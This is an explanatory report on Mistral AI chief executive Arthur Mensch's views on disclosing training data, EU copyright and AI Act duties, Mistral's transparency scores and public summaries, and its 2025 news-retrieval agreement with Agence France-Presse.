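# Arthur Mensch on training data transparency, copyright and Mistral's agreement with Agence France-Presse

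## What does European law require of AI developers on training data and copyright?

Arthur Mensch is the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that has developed large language models since 2023. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, whether or not the company discloses the training data. In January 2025 Mistral signed an agreement with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Mensch has argued publicly about how much developers should reveal about their training data and on what terms they may use other people's work. Two European laws already partly cover these questions. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market governs when a developer may copy a text without permission, and the AI Act of 2024 governs what the developer must tell the public about its training data.

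### Training and retrieval

A language model can use a newspaper article in two different ways, one of which is training. The developer copies the article into a dataset with many other documents, formats it, and has the model predict the text piece by piece, adjusting the model's parameters when a prediction is wrong. Verfassungsblog (2025) locates the copyright problem in these steps because each usually involves making a copy. After training, the model no longer uses the article itself, but a trace of it remains in the parameters, and sometimes a model memorises a passage well enough to repeat it.

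Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters. When a user asks whether trains will run tomorrow, a search tool finds a newspaper's report and the system adds its text to the model's context. The newspaper can stop this use by withdrawing the article from the index, but removing an article from a trained model is harder. A contract can also permit retrieval and forbid training, or the reverse, so readers can learn little from the word "licence" alone about what a developer may do.

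### The exceptions in the 2019 directive

A 2001 directive lets authors permit or forbid reproduction of their work, even if it is temporary or partial. The 2019 directive also gives press publishers their own right over online uses of their publications. A developer that copies protected texts for training therefore needs a licence unless an exception applies. The 2019 directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns or correlations.

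Article 3, the research exception, allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, to mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. A company building a commercial chatbot cannot rely on this exception.

The general TDM exception, in Article 4, is the one that matters to Mistral. It lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. First, the developer must have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription or because the work is free to read online. A crawler that gets around a paywall does not meet this condition. Second, the rights holder must not have opted out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work.

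For content on the open web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to opt out. The usual tool is robots.txt, a small file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. It is less clear whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms of use also counts. A German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, after it copied a picture from an agency site whose terms barred automated downloading. The first court thought that an opt-out in natural language might suffice if technology existed to detect it. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg disagreed. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the appeal ruling means that a machine must be able to interpret the opt-out, not merely detect it, and the photographer had not shown that machines could do so in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Another firm, Freshfields,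 notes that this leaves later cases open. Today's language models can easily read terms of use, so a similar case about a crawl in 2026 might well end differently.

Opting out can also mean losing readers. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Google uses the same bots to index sites for search and to gather material for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search results. This is much less of a problem with a company such as Mistral, which has no search engine that publishers depend on for readers.

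### Does Article 4 cover generative AI?

The directive dates from 2019, before chatbots reached the public, and lawyers still dispute whether what its drafters called "mining" includes training a model that generates text.

The best argument that the EU's text and data mining (TDM) exceptions cover generative AI training comes from the AI Act. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* notes that recital 105 of the Act refers to the exceptions in connection with generative models, and that Article 53 obliges developers to observe opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. That obligation would make little sense if training fell outside Article 4, because developers would then need permission for everything and nobody would have to opt out. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, criticised this link in a draft report of June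 2025, calling the Act's reference to the directive inadequate, but in doing so he rather concedes that the legislature made the link.

Opponents have a stronger argument in the three-step test, a rule of international copyright law that the 2019 directive incorporates. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that a use must pass all three steps. Web-scale copying without payment could fail the second step if it is used to build a product whose output may compete with the works it was trained on. Publishers already sell training licences, and every free copy is a sale they might have made. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market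 Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* concludes that the test, rigorously applied, constrains AI training more than most people in the debate have admitted.

National courts have given partial answers. According to Freshfields, the Hamburg court assumed that the exception covers AI training in principle, but Hannes Snellman reads the judgment as limited to the preparatory steps before training. The narrower reading is safer to rely on, since the case concerned the making of a dataset. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. Some commentators took this to mean that the exception does not cover training at all, but Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes from the text of the judgment that it does, so long as the model does not memorise the works. That condition is awkward for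 developers, because they cannot know in advance which passages a model will memorise.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds national courts. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had trained on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Among other defences, Google argued that Article 4 covered any copying (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. At the hearing in March 2026, a judge pressed Google on memorisation. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation could not be ruled out completely in statistical systems, but said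 there was no evidence of it in this case.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the Court decline to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway, for completeness, and concluded that the TDM exception permits training as a rule. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) finds no conflict with the three-step test, even though, by Schrepel's account, he accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. He also warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

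Szpunar was less favourable to developers on retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, gives two factors that decide whether a chatbot infringes the publisher's reproduction right. The first is whether it accessed the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. The second is whether its answer only reports facts, which copyright does not protect, or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable when such uses are inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

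The opinion does not bind the judges. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. If the Court follows the advice on admissibility, its judgment will not settle the training question. On balance, legal authority currently supports Article 4 as a basis for training, but the highest court has not confirmed this. The legislature may also act. In response to a call for evidence on copyright, the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) urged the Commission to resist attempts to narrow the exceptions for AI.

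### The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks, but it does not create a new copyright exception. Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one.

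The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how developers can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, and Mistral has signed. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to writing a copyright policy, keeping it current and assigning responsibility for it within the company. When they crawl the web, they must not circumvent paywalls or other effective technical barriers, and they must exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories must also take proportionate technical steps to keep their models from reproducing training material unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. They must name a contact for complaints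 from rights holders. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 53(1)(c), but following it is not a defence to a copyright claim.

### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) requires a provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Under Recital 107, the summary should help rights holders enforce their rights, but it should be "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. Open-source models are not exempt from this requirement either.

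The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), dated 24 July, determines in practice how much detail is enough. Unlike the Code, it is mandatory for every provider. It covers all stages of training, from initial training on raw text to later fine-tuning, and the level of detail required depends on where the data came from.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
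|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset (above 3% of the public data for that medium); a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data under commercial licence from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for which media (text, image, audio, video) | Licensors, works and terms |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main datasets if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names not publicly known |
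| Crawled websites | Crawlers, their purpose and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by volume of content | Remaining domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on prompts or on data from its other services, which services, and which media | The data themselves and their volume |
| Synthetic data (output of other AI models) | Names of the models that produced it, if on the market; information about any others | The generated data |

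Small and medium-sized firms only have to list the top 5% of crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Every provider also uses the form to explain how it respected opt-outs, including opt-outs that suppliers of third-party datasets honoured, and how it removed illegal content.

The Commission presents these gradations as a balance with trade secrets. It does not ask for the exact mix of sources, which developers treat as part of their secret method, and it asks for the size of the training data only in wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the amount of training text may differ by a factor of up to ten thousand between two models in that band. Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data, on the ground that the rights holders are parties to the contracts and already know what they licensed.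 That reasoning holds for the licensors, but not for researchers or competing publishers. If a developer licensed a news agency's entire archive for training, the form would show a "yes" and a tick beside "text", but not the agency's name.

Providers do not have to report retrieved material on the form unless the model learns from it. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such material may significantly influence a model's output, but lets providers choose whether to disclose it.

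Authors also cannot learn from the summary whether a particular book or article went into a model. The Commission holds that a work-by-work list would go beyond what the Act means by a summary. It recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain that the summary does not list, but this is also voluntary. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, but it does not investigate individual works. Rights holders who suspect that their work was used must still find proof elsewhere. A French bill seeks to remove this difficulty by establishing a presumption of use.

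### When the duties apply

The copyright policy and the summary became mandatory on 2 August 2025, and a provider must publish the summary no later than the day it places a model on the EU market. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. If a provider cannot reconstruct some of the information for these models despite its best efforts, it may explain the gap instead.

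In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses as a way for Brussels to buy time. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems, while enforcement against providers of general-purpose models went ahead on the original date. None of the reported delays affects the August 2027 deadline for older models, so it appears to stand. Mistral must therefore already have a summary for any general-purpose model it has released since August 2025, but it has until August 2027 for earlier ones.

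## How much does Mensch think developers should disclose, and what does Mistral disclose?

Mensch has mostly talked about disclosure while answering broader questions about regulation or open models, so readers have to piece together his position from remarks made over two and a half years. He first opposed any regulation of the models themselves, but has since accepted some transparency about training data, as long as Mistral can keep its trade secrets.

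### Mensch's statements, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 EU legislators were still arguing about whether the AI Act should cover the general-purpose models that AI applications are built on. Mensch thought it should not. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He compared language models to the programming language C, which governments don't regulate even though people can use it to write malware. They ban the malware instead. Mensch did not mention training data, but his principle is hard to reconcile with a duty to describe it, since that duty applies to developers however their models are used.

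He sounded more accommodating in an interview released on 28 March 2024 by Unsupervised Learning (2024), a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint. According to TubeGraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, Mensch said that Mistral would like to make transparency about training datasets possible but had to protect its trade secrets in a competitive market. The summary's wording may be inaccurate, but the substance matches what he told a reporter a year later. He still wanted regulators to put pressure on the companies that build applications, which would then demand more controllable models from their suppliers. He considered rules triggered by the amount of computing power an "ill-directed burden", though one that Mistral could manage.

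By March 2025, Mensch was describing European regulation as "in a workable state". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that he still considered the AI Act premature and too focused on technology, but no longer saw regulation as Europe's biggest problem. The Commission had not yet published its template for the training summary, so he cannot have been referring to the template.

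Later that month Mensch told Fortune that Mistral's approach was "as open as you can be". Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, quotes him as saying that the company shares its models' weights, the means to run them and many findings about how it built them, but keeps "some trade secrets" because of the value it brings to customers. He did not name the datasets as one of those secrets, though Goldman pointed out that Mistral does not publish them. Taken literally, his claim is wrong, since the Swiss AI Initiative, for example, releases its Apertus models with far more information about their data. Mensch could more plausibly say that Mistral is as open as it can be while still competing with much richer companies for business customers.

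Mensch made his most detailed remarks on regulation on 12 May 2026, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he complained that the EU's data protection regulation, the law on copyright and text and data mining, and the AI Act form a pile of "more or less" coherent rules. He said that they all deal with data available on the internet but have different requirements, and that each of the 27 member states has its own authority to enforce them. Mistral has a compliance team of five. He called this painful but bearable for a company of Mistral's size, and predicted that it would frighten a new founder into leaving for the United States. Mistral AI makes a similar complaint about "regulatory overlap" in a policy playbook with a foreword by Mensch.

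The rules do overlap, since a single crawled news article may contain both protected text and personal data, and a developer then has to satisfy different rules for each. But Mensch also told the inquiry that Mistral had 1,000 employees, so the compliance team makes up half a percent of its staff. His point about founders is also hard to reconcile with which developers have published a training summary. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four providers had published one, all for small or open-source models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press that month, the researchers wrote that they had given a failing grade to Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. Most of the other large developers, which have bigger legal departments,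 had not published any. Small firms may well struggle with other European rules, and Mensch considers the main burden to be the lack of a single market for company law, employment and tax.

He also told the inquiry that the AI Act would come into force in August. He was presumably thinking of the AI Office's enforcement powers. The duty to publish a summary had already applied to new models for nine months.

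### The trade-secret argument

Mensch tends to give his reasons for secrecy in a few words, usually about competition or customers. On its help pages Mistral AI adds that keeping its datasets and training methods private protects its intellectual property and helps to "maintain model quality". Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The choice, mix and preparation of training data have a large effect on how good a model is.
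2. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, so its knowledge of how to build the next one is among the few things that competitors cannot simply take.
3. A public description of the data would give competitors part of that knowledge.
4. Many of them have more money and computing power than Mistral, and could make better use of it.
5. Mistral should therefore disclose only what does not give the knowledge away.

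Few people in the field would dispute the importance of data. The third premise is the weakest, because whether a description helps competitors depends on its contents. Disclosing that 12% of the training text came from a particular archive, after a particular filter, might help them a good deal. It is much less clear that they would learn anything from the name of a large public dataset they already use.

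### The French government's proposal

Early in 2024, shortly before member states voted on the final text of the AI Act, the French government proposed a way around this problem. Instead of developers publishing the summary, a third party would collect requests from rights holders and pass them on to the developers. The government worried about exposing developers' manufacturing recipes. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, gives this account in its post *AI Act*, relying on reporting in Le Monde.

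Communia attributes the proposal to the French government, not to Mensch, and none of his statements above includes it. It is still easy to suspect that Mistral influenced the proposal, because Communia names Mistral among the companies whose secrets France wanted to protect, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advises the company.

Communia replied that the Act requires a list of ingredients, not a recipe, and that Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every bottle sold in the EU while keeping its formula secret. The association also objected that researchers and the public need to know what models learn from, and that rights holders alone would mostly use the information as leverage in negotiations. It called the scheme impractical because anyone who publishes online is a rights holder, so the intermediary would face requests from practically everyone.

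The ingredients comparison is a good answer to a government worried about protecting recipes, but it proves less than it seems to, because a food label lists ingredients in order of weight, which is roughly the information developers most want to keep secret. Communia also does not discuss an advantage of the French scheme. Depending on its design, it might have let an author find out whether a developer had used a particular book, which the public summary does not do.

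The French proposal failed. In December 2024, the French culture ministry's own advisory council on copyright, the CSPLA (2024), took a very different position in a report on what the summary should contain. It argued that a list of the main data sources would not be enough and that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected works used. It also wanted developers to show how they respected opt-outs. The Commission later adopted the recommendation on opt-outs but not the list of works.

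### When is information about data a trade secret?

The think tank Open Future, working with Mozilla, answered the secrecy argument on legal grounds. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) starts from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, under which information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Developers clearly meet the last condition. Open Future doubts that they always meet the others, and wants them to justify secrecy separately for each kind of information:

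- Web pages that anyone can visit and datasets that anyone can download are arguably not secret.
- A developer's private data may be secret, but a short description of them need not be, since nobody could reconstruct the data from it.
- Competitors may gain little from knowing how a developer anonymised its data, or from a rough account of the overall composition.

The directive allows EU or national law to require the disclosure of even genuine trade secrets in the public interest. Open Future argues that the AI Act does this for the sake of copyright, privacy and research, among other interests.

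Mistral has a possible reply to the first of these points. The directive also protects a combination of facts that is not generally known, even if each fact is public. The sites on a list of crawled domains may all be public, but the selection may reflect months of experiments. The value of that selection depends on how much developers' choices differ. In a later Open Future piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller suggest that they hardly differ, because every major developer trains on nearly all the public data it can get. If so, complete summaries would list almost the same domains. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it until the companies publish their lists.

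Mensch told the inquiry that the work had moved, since 2023 and 2024, from human feedback towards software environments, in which a model tries something, such as changing a program, and learns from whether it works. If Mistral's advantage now lies largely in such environments, it has less to lose by naming websites. The argument for secrecy is reasonable for proportions, filters and environments, most of which the Commission's template already leaves out, but it is weak for the main sources. Developers might also be reluctant to release a list of domains because it would help publishers decide whether to bring a claim, though there is no proof that this is Mistral's motive.

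### Zero out of twenty in Stanford's index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Mistral scored zero on each of the first 20, which cover how a developer acquired and processed its data and what the data consist of.

For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. Mistral did not, so the team searched its public documents, partly with an AI agent, and reviewed the results by hand. The team assessed Mistral Medium 3. Because Mistral does not offer this model for download, the index treats it as a closed developer, although the company advertises its openness.

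Some of the questions required little detail. A developer could earn one point by listing the kinds of sources it used, such as crawling, licences or synthetic data, and another by giving the amount of data to one significant figure. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that Mistral provided no information for nearly all of the questions, and quotes a help page where the company wrote, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

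The graders were rather strict on a few indicators. Mistral's terms state that it trains on data from customers on its free, Pro and Student plans unless they opt out, but the graders gave no credit for this because the terms did not directly answer their questions. Mistral's documentation also names a bot, MistralAI-User, but it fetches pages to answer users' questions and does not collect training data, so the zero for crawling is fair.

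Wan and colleagues place Mistral in the lowest-scoring group with Midjourney and xAI. The group averaged 15 points out of 100, and the other two scored 14 each, so Mistral scored between 16 and 18. The average for all developers was about 41, and IBM scored 95. Mistral's score had fallen 37 points since 2024, more than any other company's, but the drop overstates how much its conduct changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had revised its indicators and made several of them stricter, and that Mistral had prepared its own report the year before.

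Mensch has since given French deputies a little of the information the researchers wanted. Asked in May 2026 about the people who annotate training data, he said that Mistral's annotators have doctorates and work in the United States and Europe, with some in Madagascar for robotics, and that suppliers give guarantees about wages. He gave no pay rates, so his answer would probably not have earned the point for labour practices.

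### What Mistral's public summary contains

Mistral launched Ministral 3, a family of small open-weight models, on 2 December 2025, and the summary was due the same day. A week later, Open Future found only one paragraph about training data in the documentation for Mistral Large 3, a bigger model of the same generation. That paragraph mentioned public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and material from users of Mistral's products. OpenAI and Google had been about as brief about their new models.

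Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, the smallest Ministral 3 model, makes a proper attempt to complete the Commission's form. Its printed date, 31 July 2025, must be wrong, because the summary also gives the model's December launch date. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, dates it to 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. If Mistral first published it then, the summary was almost eight months late.

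Mistral reports that its training data includes more than ten trillion tokens of text and between one million and one billion images, collected up to July 2025. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and describes the others only by type, such as academic, coding or government material. It also trained on data from users of its services who had not opted out, and on synthetic data from outside suppliers and its own models, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3.

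Asked whether it had signed licences with rights holders, Mistral chose "Other" instead of "yes" or "no" and wrote that it "concludes data access agreements" for datasets that are not public. This leaves unclear whether any such agreement supplied training data for this model.

The section on crawling has the least detail. Mistral confirms that it used crawlers and states that they follow robots.txt and do not get around technical barriers. It also ticks the box for signatories of the Code of Practice, which requires the same. But it enters "NA" for the crawlers' names and describes categories such as "general-knowledge websites" and patent portals instead of listing the most-crawled domains. The template requires a list of domains even under its lighter rule for small and medium-sized firms.

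A website can use robots.txt to address instructions to a particular crawler or to all of them. A publisher that wants to refuse Mistral but remain visible to search engines therefore needs to know the name of Mistral's crawler. The name also seems unlikely to be a trade secret, since a crawler that identifies itself leaves its name in the logs of every site it visits.

### Why the lab gave a C

AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an evaluation dated 4 August, gives the summary 57.93% for transparency and 58.93% for usefulness, a C for both. The lab's *Methodology* (2026) explains that transparency means the information is clear, complete and accurate, and usefulness means people can act on it. The evaluators noted that Mistral gave neither a list of crawled domains nor a full list of large public datasets. For transparency, they gave the crawling section 40% and the section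 on data processing, which includes opt-outs, 100%.

Most of the difference between this result and the zero out of twenty comes from how the two groups measured. Stanford's team looked for specific facts about Medium 3 when Mistral had published almost nothing. Mistral released that model in May 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary for it. The Dublin lab graded the legal form for a newer model, and gave credit for things like consistency and following the template's structure.

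Mistral has since disclosed only a little more. Under Stanford's rules, the Ministral summary would probably earn the point for naming the kinds of sources used and perhaps one or two points for synthetic data. It would still earn nothing for the crawler's name, and "more than ten trillion tokens" is too vague to earn the point for size.

The lab's judgment is not independent of Mistral's critics. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla contributed to Open Future's analysis of trade secrets and helped devise the grading method. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes that method. But readers can see from Mistral's own document that the names and domains are missing.

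### Rivals and newer models

Mistral's grades are typical of large developers. The table gives a selection from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker of public summaries, as it stood on 2 December.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
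| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Ministral 3, Small 4 and Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Mistral does slightly worse than OpenAI on transparency and slightly better on usefulness. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider, including Mistral, had listed the specific websites it crawled. The lab singled out Mistral for not naming its crawlers. It also praised Mistral and Anthropic for publishing a separate summary for each model, whereas Google covers a whole family of models in one document.

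The top grades show that a developer can fill in the form properly. Pleias is French and much smaller than Mistral, which suggests that detailed disclosure doesn't require a large compliance team. Mensch could answer that neither Pleias nor the publicly funded Swiss project competes with OpenAI for big corporate contracts. That answer works less well for Aleph Alpha, a German company that also sells AI to businesses and governments.

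The tracker also lists two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, among those that need a summary but appear not to have one. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a public preview of its largest model so far on 6 October 2026, with the weights to follow at the end of the month, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported a release on 29 October. Large 4 is in none of the tracker's lists, even the one for missing summaries, so it is unclear whether Mistral has published a summary for its current flagship. The lab, citing reporting by Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating how providers have complied with the duty.

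## What did the January 2025 agreement with Agence France-Presse cover?

On 16 January 2025, Mistral and AFP announced that Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, would use AFP's reports to answer questions about current events. Neither organisation had signed a deal of this kind before. Mistral has been more open about AFP, its main news supplier, than about most of its training data, perhaps because AFP's stories are supposed to stay out of that data.

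### The terms

The agreement gives Le Chat all of AFP's text stories, about 2,300 a day, in French, English, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Arabic. According to AFP's own news report on the deal, carried by IBTimes Australia, Le Chat can also search the agency's text archive back to 1983. AFP's chief executive, Fabrice Fries, said the archive holds around 38 million articles. The deal does not include photos, videos or infographics.

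Neither side has disclosed the contract's price or exact length. They described it as "multi-year", and Fries called it "a new revenue stream" for the agency. This suggests payments over several years rather than a single lump sum, but the descriptions don't show whether Mistral pays a fixed fee or an amount based on how often Le Chat uses the stories.

AFP normally sends these stories to paying subscribers, such as newspapers, governments and businesses, so Mistral could not have collected all of them by crawling the open web. It would have needed a contract even under the broadest reading of the text and data mining exception, which requires lawful access. The deal is therefore only weak evidence that Mistral would pay for articles that anyone can read online for free.

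### From a question to an AFP story

Mistral's help pages give the example of a user asking for the latest news about the French women's football team. Web search is on by default, and the model determines whether the question needs recent information. If it does, the model calls a tool that can search the web and AFP's stories, then writes an answer from the results. This retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters.

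Mistral AI's *Websearch*, a page for software developers, shows that the underlying output alternates pieces of the model's text with references, each of which can include the title, web address and source of the cited document. According to Neowin's *Mistral AI's ChatGPT competitor now features AFP news items thanks to partnership*, users at launch saw these references as small numbers, and pressing one opened the AFP story in a window inside the chat. A button at the end of the answer listed all the sources. Mistral AI's *Browse the web with le Chat* adds that a "news" icon appears next to the usual "globe" icon when an answer includes agency stories.

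Mensch said Le Chat would draw on AFP when a question needed verified information, while answers about shopping or the weather would come "more from the web". The help pages don't explain how Le Chat distinguishes these questions, or which source it prioritises when AFP and a website conflict.

### Can Mistral train on AFP's stories?

AFP reported that Mistral will not use the agency's articles to train or develop its language models. Mensch told the agency that its content would be a separate "module", which Mistral could disconnect from its system when the contract ended. Articles used in training could not be removed this way, because they would already have shaped the model's parameters. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* include a similar promise about search in general, that the company does not train on third-party content its products display in their answers.

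The contract is private, so outsiders cannot check it for exceptions. Still, an explicit statement from one party and a matching description from the head of the other are fairly good evidence. They also make it unlikely that the AFP contract is one of the "data access agreements" Mistral mentioned in its training summary for Ministral 3.

Mistral has probably trained its models on some AFP stories anyway. AFP's customers republish its stories on their own websites, as IBTimes Australia did with the report on this deal and Fortune (2025) did with AFP's profile of Mensch. Mistral trains on Common Crawl, which probably includes some of these copies. AFP's report does not address copies obtained this way.

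### MistralAI-User and the other crawlers

Mistral uses a separate agent, MistralAI-User, for ordinary web pages. When someone asks Le Chat a question, this agent may visit a page to help answer it, and the answer may link to that page. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral crawlers*, the agent does not crawl the web automatically or collect material for training generative models. A website can set rules for it by name in robots.txt.

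By late November 2026 the same page listed two more crawlers. MistralAI-Index automatically visits sites to build Mistral's search index, and Mistral says it does not train on what this crawler collects. MistralAI-Training gathers pages for training datasets. The page gives the crawlers' names, which the Ministral 3 summary left out. A publisher can now block the training crawler and still allow the other two, which might bring it some readers.

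Refusing MistralAI-Training does not remove a site from Common Crawl, which has its own crawler. Publishers can see in their server logs which crawler visited, but they have to take Mistral's word for what it later did with the copy.

### Why each side wanted the deal

In AFP's press release, Mensch said that AFP would help Le Chat give reliable, up-to-date answers that professional journalists had verified, and that more factual answers were a key step in getting companies to adopt Mistral's technology. Mistral AI's announcement, *Purr-fectly informed* (2025), also calls the feature "particularly valuable for enterprises". Fries suggested that managers in large businesses could use it to write memos about current affairs.

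Fries's reasons were mostly commercial. AFP wanted more revenue from customers outside the media. In 2023 it made a profit of only €1.1 million on revenue of €320.1 million, and €113.3 million of that revenue was compensation from the French state for AFP's public-interest mission. Fries also stressed that both partners had European roots, and welcomed Mistral's recognition of the value of verified news.

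The announcement came just over a week after Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. AFP is a major participant in Meta's fact-checking worldwide, but Fries denied that the agreement was connected to Meta's decision. He said the talks with Mistral had begun almost a year earlier.

### Google, OpenAI and their news partners

A day before the AFP announcement, Google announced a similar agreement with the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Silicon Republic's *Google signs deal with Associated Press for Gemini news content* (2025) reports that AP would supply a feed of real-time information for Google's Gemini chatbot, also at an undisclosed price.

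OpenAI already had nearly 20 media partners, including the Financial Times, Le Monde and AP, according to The Next Web's *GenAI deals with news giants increase as Mistral partners with AFP* (2025). Its new deal with the American outlet Axios included money for Axios to expand into four more cities. That same week, OpenAI was in court against a group of publishers, led by The New York Times, who accused it of building its systems on their work without consent or payment.

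AFP reported that the agreement differed from similar deals by excluding training. This matters most when a contract ends. A developer with training rights keeps much of the benefit in its models, whereas Mistral loses access to the archive and the daily stories unless it renews. AFP therefore keeps more bargaining power, and Mistral presumably pays less at the start, though this can't be checked because the prices are secret.

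### Has Le Chat become more accurate?

Mensch's claim is plausible. A model cannot have learned about yesterday's events in training, and a news agency is a better source for them than a random website. The best available tests come from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news and checks whether chatbots repeat them.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers on average in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Le Chat's rate was 36.67%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. It had also been about 37% in 2024, according to Dataconomy (2025). The AFP agreement came between the two audits, so Le Chat's two rates are the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and they show no improvement.

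This is a poor test of the agreement's effect, though. NewsGuard attributes the general rise to the spread of live web search. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in 2024 and none in 2025, but they began picking up falsehoods from unreliable sites. AFP's stories may have spared Le Chat a similar rise, or they may have made no difference. ChatGPT had a long list of news partners and still did worse, at 40%, than Gemini, at about 17%, and Anthropic's Claude, at 10%.

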